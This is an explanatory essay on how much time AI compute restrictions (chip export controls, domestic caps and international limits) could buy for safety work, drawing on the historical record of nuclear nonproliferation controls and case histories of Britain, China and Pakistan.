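# What Buying Time with Compute Restrictions Can Accomplish for AI Safety

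## What it means to buy time by restricting compute

A compute restriction is any rule that limits who may have the chips that supply computing power ("compute") for advanced artificial intelligence, how many they may have, or what they may do with them. Developers train an AI model by running vast numbers of calculations on thousands of specialized chips in a data center, and then need more chips to run it for users. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced of these chips to China since October 2022. A growing number of researchers, and recently some heads of AI companies, have argued that AI is improving faster than people are learning to control it. They want to slow it down to give safety research and governments time to catch up, and restricting compute is one way to do that. Much of the evidence on how much time such rules buy comes from the older field of nuclear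 weapons control.

### Why chips

To build an AI system, developers need data, algorithms, compute and people who know how to combine them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for governing compute. Anyone who holds a copy of data, an algorithm or a trained model can make another, possibly without the original owner ever finding out, whereas a chip is a physical object that only one company can have at a time. Chips are also easy to count, and a cluster big enough to train a leading model is hard to hide because it fills a large building and draws a great deal of electricity.

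The supply chain for AI chips also depends on a few companies, so a government with influence over them has influence over the world's supply. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuits, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells them.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that compute restrictions have weaknesses. Better algorithms and hardware erode any fixed limit, and some narrow models could be dangerous while using little compute. Restrictions also give their targets a reason to smuggle, find loopholes, or build their own supply chain.

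### Three different restrictions

Restricting compute can mean three quite different policies, and people often use evidence for one to argue for another.

One way to buy time is to deny chips to a rival. American export controls do this by forbidding sales abroad or requiring licenses for them. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in June 2026 that the American advantage in AI will last only if policy preserves it, and that export controls exist to do so. The rival falls further behind, but such controls don't slow American developers, so the frontier (the most capable AI anywhere) moves as fast as before.

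A government can also restrict how its own AI developers use their compute without reducing how much they have. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, contains the most detailed scheme. The group wrote it after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to back international work on pacing AI. Under one of its options, companies would have to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable.

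A cap like this binds the companies at the frontier, so it slows the frontier until a developer outside the cap overtakes them. AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China in raw capability at four to eight months. It estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. That is longer than the lead because Chinese developers get much of their progress from algorithms discovered in America and from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the stronger models stop improving, Chinese developers lose that source of progress. On these figures, an American cap buys about a year at most.

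The remaining policy is an agreed limit on everyone, which the same group thinks could buy years and potentially decades. It is much harder to get, because at least two governments have to sign and each needs a way to check on the other. Idle chips may also pile up into a compute overhang, which would feed a sudden jump in AI capabilities if the deal collapses. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says most people who call for a pause have this version in mind, and it quotes the campaign group Pause AI asking for a treaty that China would sign too.

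Astral Codex Ten estimates that ordinary safety legislation, as distinct from compute restrictions, adds perhaps 1% or 2% to the cost of a training run. A country that could have trained a model ten times larger than its rival's could then train one about 9.8 times larger. Rules this light barely reduce a country's lead, but they also buy almost no time.

### Delay, lead and usable time

Delay is how much later developers reach a capability under a restriction than they would have without one. A lead is how far ahead one country or company is of another at a given moment, measured in time. A policy can change one without changing the other.

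In a hypothetical case with no restrictions, the leading country reaches some dangerous capability in January 2030 and its rival reaches it that September. Denying the rival chips would delay it by two years, and the leader never wants to get there second.

| Policy | Leader arrives | Rival arrives | Lead | Delay at the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | January 2030 | September 2030 | 8 months | None |
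| Deny chips to the rival | January 2030 | September 2032 | 32 months | None |
| Cap the leader's own developers | September 2030 at the latest | September 2030 | None | 8 months at most |
| Deny chips and cap at home | January 2032 | September 2032 | 8 months | 2 years |
| Agree on a limit for everyone | January 2032 | September 2032 | 8 months | 2 years |

Denying chips quadruples the lead, and the dangerous capability still arrives in January 2030. The leader can turn the longer lead into delay, but only by slowing itself down as well. If it does, the dates come out the same as under a treaty, though the politics do not: a rival that never agreed to wait has every reason to get round the controls. (The table leaves out copying. If the rival depends on the leader's models, it slows whenever the leader does.)

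Even a two-year delay may include little usable time, meaning time that somebody spends on safety research or governance. In the example, officials and companies might spend all of 2030 hiring inspectors and arguing over the rules. Researchers might then spend the first half of 2031 waiting for models close enough to dangerous ones to be worth studying. Serious work would run only from July 2031 to January 2032, so the two-year delay would yield six months of usable time. The same delay could yield anything from no usable time to more than six months, depending on how well the government had prepared.

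### Amodei's proposal

The best-known proposal to combine a slowdown at home with chip denial abroad comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that calls for a pause had made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Current models can teach them more, and he now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if developers spent it on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that the essay also urged Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on the use of data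 centers abroad.

The follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), appeared in November and outlines a law for the leading American developers. Amodei rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because, he argues, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He asks for a slower pace at home and for cooperation with China on safety while export controls stay in place. The size of their lead limits how much American companies can slow down without losing first place, so anyone who wants them to do so has a reason to want tight controls on China.

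Amodei's position seems milder than the view that the leader may slow down only if its rival is slowed too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, interprets him as holding that America has other means of restraining China and is already far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Domestically, Amodei would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security, which is not strictly a compute restriction. The compute limits in his plan apply to China.

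*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Some critics of the plan consider this lead too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. Since no lead is that long, he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research at once to signal to China that America is serious about one.

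Lifland, who works at AI Futures Project, also tried to estimate what Amodei's own steps would achieve. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first big stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the group's model of AI progress, this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime. (Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.) Amodei's proposed law would have a larger effect. It would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In the group's model, that delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide distributions, so the exact numbers are not reliable. But they suggest that when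 a company postpones training, dangerous capabilities may be delayed by much less than the length of the postponement, even if Anthropic may well get six weeks of security work out of its own.

### The case that controls hasten self-reliance

The table's second row is based on the assumption that chip denial only delays the rival. Many critics of export controls doubt this. A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips has to buy Chinese ones, even if they are worse. Its orders give domestic chipmakers revenue, and they learn from its complaints what to fix. A government that has seen one foreign supplier cut off will pay to replace the others before it loses them too. On this view, controls create a lead now but leave the country that imposed them worse off later, when the target has a domestic supply that no foreign government can cut off.

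An article from the Washington think tank Brookings cites work by James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies on export controls that backfired by making a technological advantage harder to keep. Beijing's hostile reaction to Amodei's September essay gives little sign that China would accept dependence on American goodwill.

Both sides could be right about different years. Brookings also describes an argument by Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman that chip policy depends largely on whether superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is near. If it is, they favor controls as tight as governments can enforce. A country that gets through the dangerous period with its lead intact may not mind much if its rival has good chips ten years later. If progress levels off instead, the lost market matters more relative to the lead.

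### Why people consult the nuclear record

Governments have been denying AI chips to a major power for about four years, but they have been trying to keep nuclear materials and equipment from one another for about eighty. Several of the targeted countries wanted a bomb badly enough to pursue one for decades. This is the longest and best-studied record of governments trying to block a technology by withholding the physical goods it requires.

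Writers on AI often compare chips to uranium. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls uranium the linchpin of atomic power and gives AI chips a similar strategic weight. It proposes restricting chips on the uranium model, but the targets are terrorists and small pariah states. Between great powers, it relies on deterrence, with each side able to sabotage the other's most threatening AI projects. Denying chips to China is a more ambitious use of the analogy than the paper's.

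A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, whose atoms can sustain an explosive chain reaction. In practice, that means plutonium or uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. Enrichment raises that share to between 3% and 5% for most power reactors and to around 90% for weapons. Enrichment plants usually use gas centrifuges, cylinders that spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift towards the wall and leave the gas near the middle slightly richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge achieves very little, so a plant links thousands of them. Reactors create plutonium in their fuel, and reprocessing extracts it chemically. Nuclear latency is how close a state without the bomb is, technically, to being able to build one. Breakout time is how long the state would need, once it decided to build a bomb, to make enough fissile material for the first one.

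In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) accept that AI and nuclear weapons both depend on scarce physical inputs, but they think the important similarities end there. Some of the differences affect how much time compute restrictions can buy.

A state building its first nuclear bomb needs a certain amount of fissile material, and a design from 1945 would still work today, so denial has permanently failed once the state has the material. In AI, a country cut off from chips has to find more of them for each new generation of models, which makes denial more powerful than it ever was with uranium. But algorithmic progress keeps reducing the compute needed for any given capability, so a compute limit that prevents this year's frontier capabilities will later permit them.

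Nuclear weapons programs also belonged to states, whereas Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable AI models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments. Companies want chips because they have products to sell, and chipmakers want to supply them. Klyman and Piliero note that Nvidia has repeatedly gotten around American controls. Inspectors would also find it harder to tell what the chips are for. Uranium enriched to 90% is strong evidence of a weapons program, but ten thousand AI chips in a warehouse could be there to design drugs, write advertisements or plan cyberattacks.

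The largest difference from uranium may be that AI models can be copied. A thief can run a stolen model the same day on whatever chips are available, whereas a stolen centrifuge design still takes years to build. Theft is often unnecessary, since many models only a generation behind the best are free to download. In testimony to the US Senate, Chhabra (2025) said that Chinese laboratories use distillation to make up for their shortage of compute. A rival's delay therefore depends partly on how fast the leader moves and how well it guards its work, which has no real parallel with uranium. AI Futures Project argues that because American companies cannot yet keep out a determined foreign intelligence service, China could have superhuman AI almost as soon as they do if they race to build it. It concludes that slowing down to fix their security might give America a larger lead than racing would.

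## How long nuclear weapons programs took before and after controls

One way to look for the effect of nuclear controls is to compare weapons programs that began before 1970 with those that began after. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect that year, and under it nearly every state without the bomb promises not to build one and accepts inspections of its nuclear plants. Most of the later programs never produced a bomb, and those that did took about ten years longer on average than the earlier programs. However, this ten-year difference is not a good estimate of the delay that controls caused.

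### Seventeen programs

The political scientist Jacques Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), counted 17 programs in which a country's top leaders had firmly decided to build the bomb. He left out countries such as Sweden and Switzerland, which most scholars think only explored the idea. Most of his dates come from a list by Sonali Singh and Christopher Way. Each program is measured from the decision to build until the country succeeded or gave up. Success means a first working nuclear test or having usable weapons that the country had not tested.

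| Country | Decision to build | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 3 | Bomb |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 4 | Bomb |
| United Kingdom | 1946 | 6 | Bomb |
| France | 1954 | 6 | Bomb |
| China | 1955 | 9 | Bomb |
| Israel | 1958 | 15 | Bomb |
| India | 1964 | 10 | Bomb |
| Libya | 1970 | 33 | Gave up |
| South Korea | 1970 | 8 | Gave up |
| Pakistan | 1972 | 18 | Bomb |
| South Africa | 1974 | 5 | Bomb |
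| Yugoslavia | 1974 | 13 | Gave up |
| Brazil | 1978 | 12 | Gave up |
| North Korea | 1980 | 29 | Bomb |
| Iraq | 1982 | 9 | Gave up |
| Iran | 1985 | 26 so far | Open at the time of the count |
| Syria | 2001 | 6 | Gave up |

All seven nuclear weapons programs that began before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Three of the ten that began later succeeded, and those took about seventeen years.

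Hymans points out that most experts had expected the opposite. In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that in ten or fifteen years even countries with little industry would not find it difficult to produce bombs. Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, two veterans of the American nuclear establishment, later wrote that a well-industrialized country could build one in less than three years. The science had long been public, after all, and most of the countries that started later had run a research reactor for years before deciding to build a weapon.

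### Why the gap is not the effect of controls

The later average comes from only three programs, South Africa's (5 years), Pakistan's (18) and North Korea's (29). Without North Korea it would be 11.5 years, and without South Africa it would be 23.5. The average also depends on when a program counts as finished. Hymans has Pakistan finishing in 1990, but *Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs*, a doctoral dissertation (Koch 2014), has it producing weapons-grade uranium in 1983 and first setting off a bomb in 1998. If Pakistan finished in 1983, its program took 11 years and the three-program average is 15. If it finished in 1998, its program took 26 years and the average is 20. Hymans calls the data "hardly unimpeachable", though he adds that other lists of programs show the same trends.

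An average over successes also leaves out the seven later programs that had not succeeded, including Libya's, which ran for 33 years. Counting every program's years, the seven early programs took 53 years in total and all succeeded, which is one success for about every seven and a half years of work. The ten later programs took 159 years and three succeeded, or one for every 53 years. By that measure, the slowdown is far larger than ten years. But several of the failed programs stopped for reasons that had little to do with technical progress. South Korea gave up under American pressure, Iraq lost a war, and Israel bombed what was probably Syria's reactor. Nobody knows how long these countries would have needed otherwise, so the larger figure is no better as an estimate of delay.

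The perfect record before 1970 may partly reflect how scholars classify failures. A country that gives up early leaves little evidence that it firmly decided to build a bomb, so scholars tend to list it as having only explored the idea. Hymans suspects that this happened to Yugoslavia. Singh and Way had listed its program as exploratory, apparently because it failed, although President Tito had ordered his scientists in 1974 to build a bomb. Hymans moved it to the main list. If some early failures, such as Nazi Germany's, should also be reclassified, the contrast between the two periods is smaller than it looks.

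Most of the later programs were also in developing countries, while most of the early ones belonged to industrial powers. Lack of money does not seem to have been the obstacle. *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (Hymans, 2013) puts average income per head at the start of a program at $3,773 for countries that built a bomb and $5,520 for countries that failed, in 1990 dollars.

Urgency may have mattered more. Matthew Fuhrmann, reviewing Hymans's book in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), argues that nobody can explain the speed of the American program without mentioning that the country was fighting the largest war in history. Brazil, by contrast, needed a bomb less as its security improved. Hymans replies that he counted only countries with committed leaders, but he accepts that some were more committed than others.

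The biggest problem with crediting the controls is their timing. Hymans describes the treaty's inspections and export bans as quite feeble until the early 1990s, and he notes that neither the inspectors nor Western intelligence services knew about Iraq's huge program until the end of the Gulf War in 1991. The historian Jayita Sarkar writes in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019) that the United States struggled to control the nuclear trade in the 1970s and 1980s because much of the equipment had civilian uses and other governments and their companies wanted to sell it. Supplier countries broadened their controls after the discovery in Iraq, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013). By the end of 1991, six of the ten later programs had already finished or been abandoned.

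The remaining four programs, in Libya, North Korea, Iran and Syria, ran partly or wholly under the tighter rules. Only North Korea's had succeeded by the time of Hymans's count, and it took 29 years. Long delays caused by tight controls could explain this record, but so could poor management of all four programs.

### Bad management

Hymans favors the second explanation. A bomb program needs many scientists and technicians, and he thinks they do good work when they have enough resources, control how those resources are used and want the project to succeed. Following the sociologist Max Weber, he distinguishes two kinds of state. In a "legal-rational" state, strong institutions stop politicians from overruling experts on technical questions. In a "neopatrimonial" state, a strongman can interfere wherever he likes, and tends to interfere more the more he wants the bomb. Most countries that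 tried to build one after 1970 were closer to the neopatrimonial kind.

Hymans's most striking example is Libya, which in 1997 bought a complete kit for an industrial-scale centrifuge plant from the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani weapons scientist who also supplied blueprints for a bomb. Libya gave up six years later, and the inspectors who came to remove the equipment found much of it still in packing crates. India was also a developing country, but it had inherited a strong civil service from British rule and needed only ten years. China needed nine, which Hymans attributes largely to a general who protected the scientists from Mao's politics.

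Hymans's reviewers accept that management matters but doubt that it explains as much as he thinks. Fuhrmann points out that the Soviet Union was a neopatrimonial state and still built a bomb in four years, faster than any other country except the United States. On the index of government capacity that Hymans uses, the United States scores lower than Britain, France, South Africa and Israel. Gaurav Kampani, another reviewer, asks why Saddam Hussein's Iraq managed to build missiles and chemical weapons if its political system ruined its nuclear program.

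Hymans answers that institutions affect how likely good management is but don't determine it, and that an exceptional manager can make up for a bad system. He also says he puts little weight on the index, which he considers very crude. His answer is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because he can credit any fast program in a badly run state to its manager. Fuhrmann's other complaint, which matters more for compute restrictions, is that Hymans claims management explains at least as much as export controls do but never compares the two in his case studies.

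### Help from abroad

If Hymans is right, controls should delay a well-run program more than a badly run one, because the well-run program could have made good use of what it couldn't buy. Libya would probably have failed even without an embargo on centrifuges. So the effect of controls depends on how well a program is managed, and a single figure for the delay would be wrong for most countries even if someone could calculate it.

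Scholars also disagree about how much foreign help speeds up a program. Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist, studies "sensitive nuclear assistance," which is help with the parts of a program that lead most directly to a bomb, such as building an enrichment plant. The Carnegie Endowment's (2010) summary of a discussion it hosted on his book *Exporting the Bomb* says that countries rarely develop nuclear weapons programs on their own, and that other governments are especially worrying helpers because they have expertise and can undermine export controls. A ban on sales by private companies may therefore achieve little if one capable government decides to help.

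Fuhrmann argues that even peaceful nuclear assistance makes weapons programs more likely, particularly in countries that face military threats. Hymans thinks well-managed programs gain a great deal from outside help, while badly managed ones gain much less and may even end up worse off. Yugoslavia sent many young scientists to train in Western laboratories, and thousands of its scientists and engineers eventually moved to the West, so Tito had few people left to carry out his 1974 order. Fuhrmann doubts that this happened in many other countries. Hymans cites statistical tests by Alexander Montgomery that support his own view. Neither view gives much reason to expect that cutting off foreign goods will delay every target equally.

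### How hard a centrifuge is to build

Controls matter even less if a country can make the restricted equipment itself, as *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues. R. Scott Kemp, an MIT nuclear engineer who once advised the State Department on nonproliferation, examined the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, along with declassified American and British government studies. He concluded that nearly any state could build the basic gas centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help and without materials that export controls can cover. A secret centrifuge program is also extremely hard to detect.

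Fourteen countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report on Kemp's research. Kemp thinks access to the technology was a constraint at first but stopped being one in the 1970s and 1980s. In a paper quoted in Milan's *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), he writes that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that enriches enough uranium for a bomb each year. The plant would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

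This is hard to reconcile with Hymans's record, in which Iraq spent about a billion dollars over nearly a decade and produced no highly enriched uranium. Iran's centrifuge program received foreign blueprints and components, yet by 2003 it had been running in secret for more than 15 years, according to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*. But Kemp and Hymans measure different things. Kemp asks what a small, competent team would need to build a simple machine, and Hymans counts how long real governments took to get a complete weapon. A government can have all the people and materials on Kemp's list and still waste twenty years. If both are right, most of the delay in the later programs had causes other than a shortage of foreign equipment, and an embargo would do little to slow a competent government determined to build centrifuges.

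Kemp attributes the change to the industrial abilities of ordinary countries, which have grown for half a century while the technology needed for nuclear weapons has stayed the same. Denying a country a fixed technology becomes less effective as its industry improves. The comparison with chips is weak here because the best AI chips keep getting better, so restrictions on them lose their effect only if the target's industry improves faster than the leader's.

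### Slowing a program indirectly

The delays described so far come from the time it takes to find or make a substitute for a controlled item. Lisa Langdon Koch's dissertation, which contains the Pakistani timeline, examines how leaders' decisions also slow programs. Leaders repeatedly decide whether to speed up, slow down or stop, and rarely push ahead at full speed after a single decision to build a bomb. Pakistan's leaders chose to go faster in 1975 and again in 1977. They slowed down in 1989, partly because they thought they already had enough to deter an attack and possibly also to reassure the United States.

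Koch tested what explains these decisions with event-history models, which estimate how likely a state is to take a certain step in a given year. Her data on starting a program cover every country from 1939. A state was most likely to start one if it had experience with reactors and a rival that had or sought nuclear weapons. Once a program was under way, domestic institutions mattered much more to its pace than foreign threats did. Governments with an independent nuclear agency were more likely to speed up, and those in which the military held more power were less likely to. Some of the dates are uncertain because leaders make these decisions in secret.

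In a 2019 article, *Frustration and Delay*, Koch argued that supply controls slow programs indirectly. Suppose a program cannot buy a special steel and its engineers need 18 months to learn to make it. The head of the program then has to ask the president for more money and admit that the bomb will be late. If the president has an election to win or a loan to negotiate, he may put the whole effort off for five years, far longer than the direct delay of 18 months.

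Her 2023 book, *Nuclear Decisions*, gives changes in the outside world as much weight as it gives domestic organizations, according to the Arms Control Association's *July/August 2024 Books of Note* (2024). It divides the nuclear age into three periods, with new ones starting in 1965 and 1975, each placing more political and legal constraints on a program than the one before. On this account, controls have a role that Hymans's argument about timing partly leaves out. Even a leaky embargo in the 1970s could have made a program burdensome enough for a hesitant leader to slow it down. The effect should be weakest in countries whose leaders will accept almost any burden, and those are the countries that worry other governments most.

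### Sanctions and the countries that never started

Penalties can also stop a program before it begins, in which case it never appears in a list of weapons programs. Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, found that once a program was under way, American sanctions succeeded in only 3 of 22 cases. They failed against Pakistan, North Korea and, for years, South Africa.

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) argues that sanctions have succeeded by deterring countries from starting nuclear weapons programs. In the late 1970s, Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible. From then on, a leader who wanted a bomb could expect sanctions, which would do the most harm in countries that relied on American trade, aid or troops. Most of those countries never started a program. The countries that did were isolated or stubborn enough to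 have accepted the consequences in advance, so sanctions rarely persuaded them to stop. This is a selection effect, because the cases we can observe are not a representative sample of those the policy influenced.

Suppose, for example, that twenty countries want a nuclear bomb and fifteen of them depend heavily on the United States. Those fifteen drop the idea when they see the new law. The other five go ahead, the United States sanctions all of them, and one gives up. Counting only the countries that were sanctioned gives a success rate of one in five, though the policy stopped sixteen of the twenty.

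Miller tested the argument on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000. He found that after the laws passed, countries that depended more on the United States were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The pattern holds whether or not he controls for membership in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Korea and Taiwan also fit the argument. Both had started their programs before the laws existed, so they had not expected sanctions, and both gave in under pressure.

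Most reviewers in Saunders and colleagues' discussion of Miller's later book find this convincing, but two raise problems that affect any attempt to measure the effect of controls. Julia Macdonald notes that the main supplier countries began to coordinate their export rules in the same years that Congress passed the laws, which makes their effects hard to separate. Sarkar doubts that the threat was as credible as Miller believes, because Washington made many exceptions. For instance, it ignored Pakistan's program when it needed Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

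Miller also thinks rewards work less well than sanctions. Andrew Coe, another reviewer, suspects the rewards failed because the countries expected to receive them whatever they did. *The Right Tool* (Petrovics 2021) compared a range of policies across countries and found that offers of lasting cooperation had the best prospects, while some of the most prominent coercive policies were the most likely to backfire.

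Deterrence of this kind does little against a country that has already started, and China is well past that point in AI. For a determined program, the 3 cases in 22 are a better guide than the hidden successes, though still an imperfect one. Most sanctions cut a country's trade or aid and leave it to decide whether the bomb is worth the loss. Chip controls take away something the program itself needs, so they could slow it even if the government never reconsiders. Miller's argument may still apply to countries that have not yet tried to build advanced AI and that depend on America for much else.

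### Countries that stop short

Some countries acquire most of what they need for a bomb and go no further. A dataset by Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach tracks this capacity, known as nuclear latency, by recording which countries have had plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing plutonium. Counting these plants makes sense because getting the fissile material is usually the hardest step, but their presence is a poor predictor of when a country will build a bomb. Volpe (2015) notes in *Proliferation Persuasion* that only a handful of countries have ever acquired this technology and that, over the past five decades, most of them have put off building weapons or decided against it.

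Civilian nuclear power gives a country skills useful for building weapons, but *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) finds that its political effects make proliferation less likely, partly because a secret weapons program alongside it is more likely to be discovered. The political scientist Scott Sagan calls a single measure of nuclear latency a "quixotic goal" because technology and political choices keep influencing each other.

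A country may build a nuclear bomb decades after it first could. A control that postpones its ability to build one by three years may have no effect on when it does so, if it was going to wait anyway. Companies that sell AI, by contrast, tend to release a profitable capability soon after they have it, so delaying the capability should affect what they do more directly.

### How much delay a determined program might suffer

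None of these studies isolates the effect of supply controls on a program that its leaders were committed to finishing. The closest thing to an estimate comes from comparing roughly similar countries before and after 1970. South Africa, which had relatively strong state institutions, took five years, about one less than Britain or France. Pakistan and North Korea took an average of twenty-three and a half years, about fourteen more than the average of nine and a half for China and India, the two poor countries with early programs.

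A reasonable but rough estimate of the delay is zero to about fourteen years for a determined program that eventually succeeds. Each comparison rests on three or four countries. The upper figure also includes everything else that slowed Pakistan and North Korea, and India had a head start because it already had separated plutonium when its project began. Controls could account for most of the fourteen years or very little of it. The range excludes programs that never finish, for which the delay has no upper limit.

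The low end has somewhat better support when the target is competent. South Africa's speed, Kemp's centrifuge histories and Hymans's account of management all suggest that capable engineers who are free to run their own work can get around a shortage of foreign equipment in a few years at most, provided the technology doesn't advance in the meantime. China's leading AI companies look much more like groups of such engineers than like Libya's bomb program. Anyone who predicts from the nuclear record that controls will delay these companies by ten years or more would have to base the prediction mainly on how much harder chips are to make than centrifuges.

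## Six nuclear programs under denial, sabotage and attack

Histories of single weapons programs reveal more about what happens inside a program when it loses a supplier or a building than comparisons of groups of countries, which reveal little. Historians can usually find out what the engineers did next and whether their government gave them more money. Every estimate of delay is still partly a guess, because historians cannot know when the program would have finished without the pressure. For Iraq, estimates range from a delay of fifteen years to a net speedup.

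### Britain after 1946

Britain was a junior partner in the American bomb project during the Second World War, and about twenty of its scientists worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapon. In August 1946 the United States passed the McMahon Act, which made it a crime to share nuclear weapons secrets with any foreign country, including Britain. Five months later a small group of ministers approved building a British bomb.

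The returning scientists remembered a great deal about the bomb's design. They knew much less about making plutonium, because the Americans had kept most of them away from the production reactors at Hanford, in Washington State. British engineers therefore designed their own reactors, cooled by air instead of water, and built two at Windscale on England's northwest coast. The first started up in 1950, and Britain tested a plutonium bomb in October 1952.

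There is no firm figure for the delay, but American drawings and advice might have saved Britain a year or two. They could hardly have saved much more, because Britain would still have had to build the reactors and run them long enough to make plutonium, in an economy so poor that the government was rationing bread.

The cutoff made British leaders keener to have their own bomb. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, reportedly told colleagues in 1946 that Britain needed a bomb with a Union Jack on it, whatever the cost. As late as 1949 the two governments were discussing a merged program in which America would make some of Britain's bombs. If the wartime partnership had continued, Britain might have had weapons sooner and a smaller weapons industry of its own. The United States resumed full cooperation in 1958, after Britain tested hydrogen bombs.

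The cutoff may also have made the program less safe. Graphite stores energy when neutrons bombard it, and British engineers had limited data on how this happens inside a reactor. In October 1957 one of the Windscale reactors caught fire while its operators were trying to release the stored energy. American experience might have helped them, but the two countries' reactors differed enough that nobody can be sure.

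### China after 1960

In October 1957 the Soviet Union, which was already helping China build nuclear plants, promised China a sample bomb and the technical drawings. It withdrew the promise in June 1959. In the summer of 1960 it recalled all its advisers from China, including about two hundred who worked on nuclear projects.

By then the Soviet Union had delivered most of the equipment for an enrichment plant at Lanzhou. It had done much less on the reactor China wanted for making plutonium, so Chinese planners put the reactor aside and concentrated on uranium. Lanzhou produced weapons-grade uranium in January 1964, and China set off its first bomb that October. According to *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, this was three years ahead of the original target date.

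The Soviet withdrawal may have slowed China's program even though it finished early. The planners may have chosen a cautious target, and Chinese engineers spent the early 1960s, partly during a famine, working out things that the advisers could have told them. The delay could plausibly have been anywhere from almost nothing to two or three years. Moscow probably acted too late to cause a longer one, because it had already delivered the plant, which was most of what it could have withheld.

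The Chinese project took the code name 596, after June 1959, the month Moscow broke its promise. In 1961 some officials wanted to pause the project because the country could not afford it. Chen Yi, the foreign minister, is said to have answered that China should build the bomb even if people had to pawn their trousers. In late 1962 the leadership put Premier Zhou Enlai in charge of a commission that could demand people and materials from any ministry.

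Another two or three years of delay in the early 1960s could have turned into more than ten, because in 1966 Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, a decade of purges during which many scientists ended up working on farms. Hymans argues that if the general running the project had been merely competent, China would not have had a bomb when the purges began and probably still would not have had one when they ended. China's nuclear submarine project, under way at the same time, did stall this way. Soviet leaders could not have planned on the purges. The value of a short delay depends on what happens during it, which the government imposing the delay can rarely foresee.

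### Pakistan's centrifuges

India's nuclear test in 1974 alarmed the countries that sold nuclear equipment, and seven of them formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export rules. Pakistan, which had started its own weapons program in 1972, soon began to lose suppliers. Canada stopped providing fuel for Pakistan's power reactor at the end of 1976. In 1978, France backed out of an agreement to sell Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium, under American pressure.

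Pakistan already had another route. A. Q. Khan had been working in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, a European enrichment company, and he took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan in late 1975. He then recruited businessmen and engineers, many of them in Europe, to get him the parts. Khan later told an Egyptian newspaper that he had relied on front companies, including some in Japan and Singapore, which added 15% to 25% to the price (Albright 2001, *Preventing Illegal Exports*). Pakistan's program had its government's full support and could easily afford the markup.

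Pakistan was making weapons-grade uranium by about 1983, but its first reactor suited to making plutonium for bombs did not start up until 1998. The controls therefore seem to have delayed the plutonium route by many years and the bomb itself by far less. It isn't clear that the French plant would have given Pakistan a bomb any earlier, because Pakistan would still have needed used reactor fuel to put through it and a way to stop inspectors from noticing. Buying parts in small lots under false names must have slowed the centrifuge program, though. A reasonable guess at the overall delay is zero to five years, and the evidence does not support a more precise estimate.

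Pakistan put more effort into speeding up its program in the 1970s, just as suppliers were starting to refuse sales. It also got help from China, which gave it a bomb design in the early 1980s. The design may have saved Pakistan some of the time it had lost to Western controls.

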